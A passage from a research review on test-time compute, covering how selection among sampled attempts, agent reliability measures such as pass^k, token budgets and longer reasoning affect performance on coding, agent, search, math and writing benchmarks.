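Tests were also of limited use in choosing among patches from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues combined their own selected patches with those from four leading systems. Coverage rose to 80.8%, but selection reached only 66.2%, compared with 60.9% for a random pick. Selection therefore recovered 27% of the gap between a random pick and full coverage, and it beat the best of the five systems by 3.4 points.

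In all these results, a patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests, so they miss the kind of error that Stroebl and colleagues found. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a larger resource for studying how well tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. It contains 82,579 patches, about two-thirds of them incorrect, for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. However, it also relies on official tests to determine which patches are correct.

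### Selectors that only read

Running tests on a large project can require a separate software setup for each issue. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that having a model score a patch by reading it takes less work but can be less reliable, because the model may respond to the patch's style instead of its function.

The scoring model that Jain and colleagues trained has this weakness. Its accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6% without the session, although only the patch determines whether the fix works. For one failed attempt, the passages that most influenced its favorable score included the first model's statement that the fix worked.

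Iyengar used attempts and scores from the same project to study when such a verifier is worth using. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the system had no other attempt to submit instead. A team that would rather receive no patch than a wrong one might still accept this loss.

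With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than any threshold Iyengar tried. With 16 attempts, it was 4.4 points better than the best threshold. The verifier scored a correct patch higher than a wrong patch for the same issue about 75% of the time. The figure was 79% when the two patches could come from different issues, because the score partly reflects how easy an issue is, which doesn't help in choosing between patches for the same issue.

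Comparing patches with each other avoids the need for a reliable absolute score. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes newer selectors that hold tournaments among small groups of attempts, which takes more model calls than scoring each attempt once. Pairwise comparison also worked better than separate scores on written proofs.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines comparison with finer scores. A model reads two attempts and rates each on a 20-step scale. An ordinary judge model reports only its most probable rating, so a good and a bad attempt often tie. This method instead averages all 20 ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It then runs a tournament in which every attempt is compared with a few of the strongest. The method runs no new tests, though the records of the attempts may include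 results from tests run along the way.

### The same selector on software and math

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with math. In its method, a model first rejects attempts that look wrong, then compares the rest in pairs. The attempt that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0% of issues in a single attempt. With eight attempts, coverage (the share of issues that at least one attempt fixed) was 79.0%, and accuracy after selecting one attempt per issue was 76.4%. Selection therefore captured 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 85% on the two hardest levels of MATH and 77% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, so the 78% is slightly uncertain. Even so, these results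 give little support to the idea that selection works much better on math.

The same method did far worse on patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, recovering 24% of the gap. It recovered 40% when Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the selector more information about the project. The patches were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from better selection.

The extra information raised the chance of preferring a correct patch to a wrong one from about 54% to 59%. Their theory shows why such a small advantage could matter. If a comparison is right with probability ½ + σ, the chance that a majority of r independent comparisons is wrong is at most

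e^(−2rσ²)

By this formula, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes about 1,440 comparisons when σ is 0.04 and about 285 when it is 0.09. In practice, repeated comparisons may share the same mistakes, as Iyengar's judge models did on math, in which case they help less than the formula suggests.

### How much room newer models leave

Selection can add less when the model is stronger. Jain and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt and 70.3% with the best of several attempts. The 8-point gain removed about a fifth of the errors, but they give no coverage figure, so the share of the possible gain that selection recovered is unknown.

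By July 2026 the possible gain from selection was smaller. Kwok and colleagues selected among attempts from three models that fixed 76.1% of the issues on average. At least one of the three fixed 84.4%, so even perfect selection could have added only 8.3 points. Their method fixed 78.2%, which closed 25% of that gap and was only 1.4 points above the best of the three models. It removed 9% of the errors left by an average single attempt. For GPT-5.4 nano, selection among eight attempts had removed 28%, the same share as for written proofs.

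These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Three attempts are less likely to include a correct patch than eight, and more attempts from the stronger models would probably raise coverage. But some issues may remain unsolved. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified and found 26 of the 500 issues that none had solved. Even a perfect selector with one attempt from every system would therefore have solved only 94.8% of the issues. Another 41 issues had been solved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

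## What changes when the model has to act over many steps?

To fix a software bug, a model reads files, edits them and runs commands before it submits a patch. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. A program carries out each action the model chooses, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next action. The same loop lets a model search the web, operate a desktop computer or handle a customer's request. A software project is easy to copy, so a system can start over any number of times, but many other tasks don't allow this.

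### One exchange per order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models as customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to exchange two items. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should list both items before it acts. GPT-4o exchanged the first item right away and then could not exchange the second.

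On the kennel problem, a wrong sample does no harm if the system never submits it, but the exchange takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. To sample five conversations and keep the best, a system would need five copies each of the database and the customer. Researchers can provide these because they simulate the shop and the customer, but a real shop cannot. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in a real shop has one chance to serve the user.

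The result also differs in form from the answer to a math problem. Tau-bench checks whether the final database matches the only correct one and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. A system without the answer key can judge the record of messages and actions. In principle it could also run the task several times and choose the most common final database, much as a system can group programs by their output, but the simulated customer may say different things in each run.

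An early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent can never repair a mistake, a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Agents do notice and repair some mistakes, so real runs may fail less often. Still, GPT-4o did worse on the retail tasks that required more changes to the database.

Finally, each attempt costs far more. The written solution to the kennel problem takes around a hundred tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, and millions on work that takes an hour, according to *More compute, more capability* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average price, a hundred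 attempts at one task would cost $1,000.

### Coverage and reliability

An agent that succeeds at a task 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of succeeding all four times. The first figure, called coverage, matters to someone who can discard the failures. A shop that serves four customers with the same request needs every attempt to succeed, so the second figure, which measures reliability, is the relevant one.

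Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. If six of eight attempts succeeded, any four of them include at least one success, so coverage is 100%. All four are successes in only 15 of the 70 possible choices, so pass^4 is 21%.

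On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, but when it attempted each task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. That is still much better than the 2% expected if every task had been equally hard. Some tasks were easy enough for it to complete almost every time, while it repeatedly failed others. This unevenness raises reliability and lowers coverage, which is also why ten attempts covered fewer MATH problems than the average accuracy suggested.

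Newer models than GPT-4o have the same problem. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that the leading models of 2025 still struggled to complete tau-bench tasks reliably as the number of trials grew. *SEATauBench* (2026), which uses corrected versions of the tasks, divides pass^k by single-attempt accuracy to separate consistency from skill. For GPT-4o, with eight attempts at each retail task, that ratio is about 0.4.

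Extra attempts can improve reliability only if the system runs them in copies of the environment and chooses one before anything takes effect. With a perfect selector, the agent in the first example would succeed 97% of the time for every customer. The benefit depends on how accurately the selector identifies which finished runs succeeded.

### Four attempts at four kinds of task

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench, a test built from 496 tasks in seven existing sets. Five models attempted each task four times, and the coding attempts ran in isolated containers so that they could not interfere with one another. The study compared two ways to choose among the attempts without an answer key: voting among answers that a model had grouped by meaning, and comparing the attempts' records in pairs, with each winner facing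 the next attempt.

The table averages the results over the five models. The math tasks require calculations from facts scattered through long documents.

| Domain | Single attempt | Coverage with 4 attempts | After voting | After pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| Math in long documents | 38.0% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 42.7% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | – | 25.2% |
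| Tool use, including customer service | 52.3% | 66.4% | – | 52.2% |

Voting recovered 57% of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage on web search and 58% on math. The subjects differ greatly, but both have final answers that a model can match across attempts. The table omits voting figures for coding and tool use because Li and colleagues calculated them from the attempts' true results, which a user could not know.

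Pairwise comparison recovered 64% of the gap on coding, 49% on search and only 23% on math, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. On tool use it recovered none of the gap on average, though it raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 9 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9. Li and colleagues tried up to 16 attempts on coding and tool use with two of the models, and scores still fell short of coverage.

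These shares are rough. Two answers can only agree or tie, so voting between them should not beat a single attempt on average. Yet voting between two answers added 3 of the 6 points that voting gained on search. The first attempts may have been unlucky, or the model that grouped the answers may have picked the better one when they disagreed.

Li and colleagues also tested longer runs. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the program prompted it to continue until the text reached a set length. When they raised that length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy on tool use fell from 45% to 37%. Coding accuracy rose from 14% to 20% at 96,000 tokens and then fell to 15%. Some agents no longer gave correct answers they had found in shorter runs. Summaries of earlier work and feedback from GPT-5 raised some scores but did not prevent the later decline.

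Once an agent has completed a customer's request, any further changes it makes to the records can only do harm, so forcing it to continue is a severe test. Performance might fall less if the agent could stop when it judged the work complete.

### Choosing among long records

GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 165 of them to compare methods for choosing among four attempts by GPT-4.1 at each question.

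| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 55.8% | 0% |
| Voting | 56.8% | 8% |
| Scoring each attempt separately | 59.4% | 27% |
| Choosing from all four together | 63.0% | 54% |
| Coverage | 69.1% | 100% |

Voting raised the score by only one point, or fewer than two questions. A judge model that was given all four attempts together raised it by seven points, about as much as nine or more votes often add on a hard math test.

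Using different models also helped. Four attempts, one each from GPT-4.1 and three individually weaker models, covered 74.5% of the questions. Different models probably fail on different questions, so an attempt from a second model may add more than another attempt from the best one.

In theory, a system could do even better by choosing among attempts at every step instead of among finished runs. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each right 80% of the time. A single run succeeds 11% of the time, and at least one of four runs succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent instead makes four attempts at each step, and an exact check picks a correct one whenever there is one, the task succeeds 98% of the time. Both methods take four times as many steps as a single run.

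Few tasks have such a check for a single step. When Zhu and colleagues let a judge model choose among four options at every step, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% from choosing among whole runs. Choosing step by step did better on the hardest questions, but it solved only two more of the 26. A search that looks useful halfway through a run may turn out not to help, so a judge may need to see how the run ends.

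Whole runs are also hard to judge. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tested ways to select among runs on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. A judge that scored each run separately helped slightly with about four runs, but its choices got worse at around ten. Comparing the runs with one another worked better. With the same ten runs from GPT-5 Mini, this method reached 60.2% when given a narrative of what the agent did and 55.0% when given a short summary, so the gain came from presenting the evidence better.

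*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) shows that the gain from choosing among several runs depends heavily on the judge. With ten stored runs per task, the best verifier raised success from 22.9% to 45.5%, while selection by GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than a single run. The comparison covers only 14 tasks. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents pick the sound record less often when it appears with four to seven flawed ones than when it appears with one. Some of that drop is inevitable, since a guess among more records is less likely to be right. The drop was largest when judges had to assess how the agent had worked, which meant comparing several long records.

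### Answers that are short but hard to find

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best counterexample to the idea that selection fails when a model acts over many steps. Its 1,266 questions have short factual answers, but an agent may need dozens of searches to find one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes the space of possible answers as vast. Wrong answers can therefore vary widely, as they do in arithmetic.

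Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three open models eight times on each question in samples of 100 to 155 questions from BrowseComp and five other sets. One method of selecting a final answer was a plain vote. Another, a form of best-of-n, submitted the answer in which the agent had reported the highest confidence.

They also built AggAgent, a system that merges the runs instead of choosing one. A model looks at the eight final answers, searches the records for keywords, reads the passages it needs and writes a new answer. The table shows the average gain in points over a single run.

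| Task | Form of the answer | Voting | Highest confidence | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | short | 7.6 | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (fixed set of documents) | short | 7.6 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | short | 4.6 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | complete list | – | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | long text | – | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | long text | – | 0.4 | 7.4 |

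Voting over eight runs improved accuracy on BrowseComp about as much as it had for reasoning models on hard contest math. Using the agent's confidence to choose among the eight answers helped far more. The smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered 27% of the questions correctly in a single run and 59% in at least one of eight. Voting closed about 17% of that gap, and using confidence closed about 76%. An agent that has found a page matching every clue has good reason to be confident, even if its other seven runs found nothing.

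Using an agent's confidence in its answer can also reduce the number of runs. *BrowseConf* (2025) had web agents start another run only when they were unsure of their answer. The agents needed between two and six runs on average and generally matched or beat a vote among ten runs.

Choosing by confidence added almost nothing on medical advice and research reports, where Lee and colleagues found that the agents' confidence was a poor guide to quality. In their tests, a version of AggAgent that had to pick one run also did much worse on these tasks than the version that merged the runs. Good material was spread across the runs, so no single run was clearly best. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a merged answer about which companies cared about a topic was better than any of the answers it drew on.

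The gains from merging are good evidence that extra attempts can help with long answers even where voting and best-of-n fail. However, a judge model scored these texts against lists of points to cover. Merged reports tend to cover more points, so this measure may overstate the gain for a reader who wants a concise report.

### Success against token budget on security exercises

In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system, and a program can immediately check whether the model has succeeded. AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

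AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers two longer exercises, one of 32 steps and one of 7. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of leveling off. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench Hard, however, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

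The security tests favor large budgets because the program signaled success to the model and the run then ended, so extra tokens could not undo a success. The agents in General AgentBench had no such signal and had to continue even if they had already succeeded. AISI notes that even in a security exercise, some extra steps only prolong a run in which the model has already made a fatal error.

These results come mainly from longer runs, so they don't show that many separate attempts would do as well. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where nothing persists between actions, and least on tasks where the model's changes to its environment persist. If a task needs an hour of uninterrupted work, several short attempts may all end before the work is done.

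Adding more separate attempts can quickly stop helping, even when a program scores each one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. By their account, a single agent's average result is so low that even the best of 100 is often poor. Teams raise the average, and running ten of them still gives several results to choose from.

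*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with repeated sampling on a rating scale like the one used in chess. If one set of samples is ten times as large as another, its best sample beats the other's best with odds of 10 to 1, a gain of 400 rating points. Repeated sampling achieves this gain only if something can identify the best sample. Four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought a smaller gain than the last.

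### Format, subject or feedback?

With the same models and number of runs throughout, Lee and colleagues found that the gain from choosing by confidence fell from 20.9 points on BrowseComp to less than half a point on long texts. In General AgentBench, voting produced nearly equal results on search and math. Together, these findings suggest that the form of the answer matters more than the subject when a system has to choose without an answer key.

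Whether a task has short answers explains only part of the difference in gains. Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA both have short answers, yet selecting answers by confidence gained only half as much on Humanity's Last Exam as on BrowseComp, and voting hardly helped on GAIA. Coding attempts have no short answer to count, but pairwise comparison recovered more of the gap on coding than on math.

The security exercises provide little evidence about the effect of answer form, because no selector had to compare answers. Their advantage was a clear signal of success. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such a signal on Humanity's Last Exam, keeping the questions and the form of the answers the same. Allowing repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct. The same signal made no clear difference on FrontierMath, a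 set of very hard math problems, though that comparison had only 12 problems.

A shop's customer may also provide a signal by complaining that the second item is missing, but by then the agent has used the only exchange allowed for the order.

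## Does longer reasoning carry over better than sampling and selection?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length and then gives one answer. There are no samples to choose among, so the method needs neither matching answers nor a verifier while the model is in use. In principle it could help with a letter or a legal memo as much as with the kennel problem.

However, longer reasoning may still depend on easy grading during training. Developers trained the first reasoning models largely on mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can grade. The model writes a solution, the program checks it against an answer key or a set of tests, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more probable. The model gradually learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. Those habits may be of little use on an essay. Verifiers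 trained on math barely helped in history and philosophy, while one that Zeng and colleagues trained on a wider range of subjects helped more. Reasoning could have the same limitation.

### Step-by-step answers before reasoning models

Before reasoning models existed, people got longer reasoning with prompts such as "think step by step", which make a model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of answering with and without a chain of thought from 110 papers. Writing out the steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with the steps and 56.1 without.

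Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues found that written steps mainly help a model carry out calculations and other formal operations, which a commonsense question about where on a river to catch water in an upright cup doesn't involve. Ease of grading doesn't explain this pattern, because most of the tests outside math had multiple-choice or short answers, which a program can grade just as easily. The form of the answer also made little difference. On a test with free-form responses scored by a judge model, planning the response first brought only a mild improvement.

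These experiments used ordinary models with a prompt, so they don't show what reinforcement learning can add.

### The gain in training compute

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. It plotted benchmark scores against training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then used the curve to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, that was about 9 times the training compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model from which OpenAI probably developed o1.

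Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably increased compute by less than 20%.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate how much of the gain came from training and how much came from using extended thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because their effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about threefold from each.

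The method also makes every answer longer. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning thinking on multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the predecessor. For comparison, GPT-3 with its verifier used about 200 times as much computation per problem for a gain of 26.

These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. Newer models in a family also benefit from better training methods, so the curve may overstate how much compute raises scores and make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is.

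Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. The improvement is much wider than the one Sprague and colleagues found for prompting, which counts against the idea that only math tasks benefit.

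Two of the tests with little improvement were a creative-writing benchmark and GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Fiction is hard to grade, which fits the idea that the gains now depend on grading during training. But a guess at latitude and longitude is easy to grade, so GeoBench needs another explanation. Perhaps models interpret images poorly, or developers did little to train them for this task. However, reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test with images. Several also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, even though GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

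The share of real tasks that gain nothing is probably higher than one in ten. Benchmarks tend to use closed questions with easily verified answers, and Epoch AI warns that reasoning models do best on such tasks.

### Calendars, routes and mazes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five reasoning models and four conventional ones on eight tests. Besides contest math and science questions, the tests included scheduling meetings, finding the shortest route through a set of points, solving logic puzzles and answering questions about mazes and maps. Reasoning models improved results on all of these tasks, though by different amounts.

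The benefit also depended on difficulty. When the scheduling problems had more constraints, the models wrote longer answers and kept much of their accuracy. On the route problems, their answers stopped getting longer after about the sixth level of difficulty, and accuracy fell quickly. Longer answers were also not necessarily better. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy.

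Balachandran and colleagues compared the best reasoning model's accuracy on a single attempt with the weakest model's coverage over five attempts. The best reasoning model was far ahead on the math contests, logic puzzles and route problems, so even a perfect selector could not have made up the difference with five samples. On GPQA Diamond and the map questions, it was only 3.5 and 5.5 points ahead of GPT-4o's coverage, but both tests are multiple-choice, so some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses.

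With many more attempts and a perfect check, GPT-4o rose from 42% to 95% on the easier route problems, nearly matching o1. Extra attempts did not help significantly on the harder problems. Longer reasoning can therefore reach some solutions that a conventional model rarely or never samples, which matters most on hard problems.

Balachandran and colleagues found that reasoning models scored lower in chemistry and biology than in physics, although they wrote more on the chemistry and biology questions. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning doesn't help every subject equally. The evidence is weak, because the questions may simply be harder, and a low score can still reflect a large improvement.

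All eight tests have definite right answers. The study left out social and commonsense reasoning, where, according to the study, any recent progress might come from training on human preferences instead of longer reasoning. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tests a small part of what was left out by having models label the feelings that short texts express. Turning thinking on helped in 12 of 14 comparisons with detailed emotion labels, but it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

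### Missing facts and misread pictures

A model cannot work out some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from the question alone. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without letting them look anything up. They varied how long each model reasoned and told most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure.

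For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve, but mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. Turning thinking on can also help a model, even if thinking for longer adds little.

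Longer reasoning often produced more false answers. For the smaller version of GPT-5, the share of wrong answers on one test rose by more than 15% as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. On the same test, 95% of the new false answers from the open model gpt-oss-20b were to questions it had declined to answer when its reasoning was shorter. In one case, its reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", added made-up supporting details and ended by giving a wrong date with fairly high confidence.

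Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the limit. Reasoning only processes what the question and the trained model already contain, so it cannot add information about an arbitrary fact missing from both. The wording of a math problem, however, usually determines its answer, and more computation can help the model work it out. The same limit applies to voting among a model's own samples, but not to agents that can search the web, which is one reason they could gain so much from extra attempts on BrowseComp.

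A similar problem arises when a model misreads a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in a single attempt, but over repeated attempts they consistently answered all four variants correctly in only 85.8% of groups on average.

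Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbolic tasks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the questions (58%) include images, so the mix of questions partly explains the concentration of errors. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had answered its original version wrongly. The test is therefore a collection of known weak points, and its error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

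A related test of visual judgment supports the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. If a model miscounts the objects it sees, it reasons from a wrong number, and thinking longer may not correct the error.

The answer to the mug question is 4, which is as short and easy to grade as any answer in GSM8K, so a checkable answer is not enough for longer reasoning to help. Longer reasoning can also fail to help on text puzzles with exact answers. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. When the prompt contained one worked example, turning thinking on lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9%. A Gemma model did about equally well with or without thinking on tasks it had already nearly mastered.

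### Writing with thinking on and off

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared math and writing using the same models. The table shows scores for two Qwen3 models. The smaller is a single model given different instructions for the two modes, while the larger has a separately trained version for each. The writing scores measure quality, and the math scores measure how many answers were correct.

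| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-30B, thinking off | Qwen3-30B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 88.2 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 24.6 | 73.9 |

Thinking more than tripled the smaller model's score on AIME but added less than a point on writing. Points on the two kinds of test are not equivalent, but that alone can't explain so large a difference. Thinking also did not clearly carry over to writing any better than voting did, which added up to 0.30 points out of ten for the smaller models that Ahmed and Elafifi tested.

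To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues had a Claude model classify the steps in the reasoning. Checking and correcting answers were important to success on math problems, but on writing tasks the models mostly planned what to include and seldom checked or revised a draft. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives a more basic reason to expect a difference. Its theory treats reasoning as choosing a path toward one of a limited set of valid answers, so it may not apply to creative writing, where the range of acceptable answers is enormous.

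Checking and revising could still help with writing. A model could reread its draft of a report and find a false citation, a contradiction or a missing section. If the problem is that training never rewarded such checks, training that rewards them should help.

### Rewards without an answer key

Two substitutes for an answer key are in common use. One is a reward model trained on human preferences. The other is a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies to the response. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives a typical formula for the reward from a rubric with k criteria:

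reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report meets the first and third, its reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Training can then make high-scoring reports more probable, as it does with correct solutions in math.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a reward model to train small models on ordinary user requests. They trained two versions of each model, one with reasoning before the response and one without, so their results separate the effect of thinking from that of the training. The chat score in the table is the average of three tests.

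| Starting model | Chat, no thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, no thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Thinking raised the chat scores of all four models by 3.3 to 8.2 points. On creative writing, it added 1.3 points on average but lowered one model's score. Models of similar size whose reasoning training had focused on math scored 10 to 25 points lower on these tests on average. This is good evidence that longer reasoning can help outside math, and that the training tasks largely determine where it helps.

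Training contributed more than thinking, at least for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning without thinking raised the model's chat score from 18.5 to 35.8, and thinking added another 8.2 points. Someone comparing a new reasoning model with an older model that doesn't reason would attribute both gains to reasoning.

Liu and colleagues taught a model to criticize its own drafts. One model wrote a text, and a judge model assessed it against a rubric. The first model then rewrote the criticism as its own reasoning and revised the text. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score, trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of the whole process, and then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000 requests. The rewards depended on whether the final text beat a good reference text and whether each criticism in the reasoning was sound and led to a change.

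Training raised the model's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8, close to the 85.9 of the much stronger GPT-5. Before this training, turning thinking on had added only 0.6 points. But better texts to imitate account for more than half of the gain from the first stage of training. That stage raised the score to 80.7 with the full examples and to 76.7 with only the finished texts, without the criticism and revision.

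Judge models also scored both the training and the test, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to what such models reward. *Autorubric* (2026) supports this concern with a small experiment on rubric rewards, in which the model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format but still failed some criteria about content and facts. Its improvement on a separate instruction-following test was small enough to be due to chance.

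There is less evidence on professional work. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, it covered 72.5% of the key points in research reports, up from 63.8%, and contradicted slightly fewer of them. Corrections of facts and logic made up 35% of the useful revisions in these reports, compared with 20% in general writing. A research task comes with source material that the model can check its draft against.

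Expert translation between Chinese and English improved less convincingly. The accuracy score rose from 18.8 to 23.5 but stayed far below GPT-5's 42.6, perhaps because a small model lacks specialist knowledge that revision can't supply. Stronger models may face a similar limit on medical advice, since far larger token budgets had barely raised their scores on HealthBench Hard.

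## Why does the same method get such different compute equivalents?

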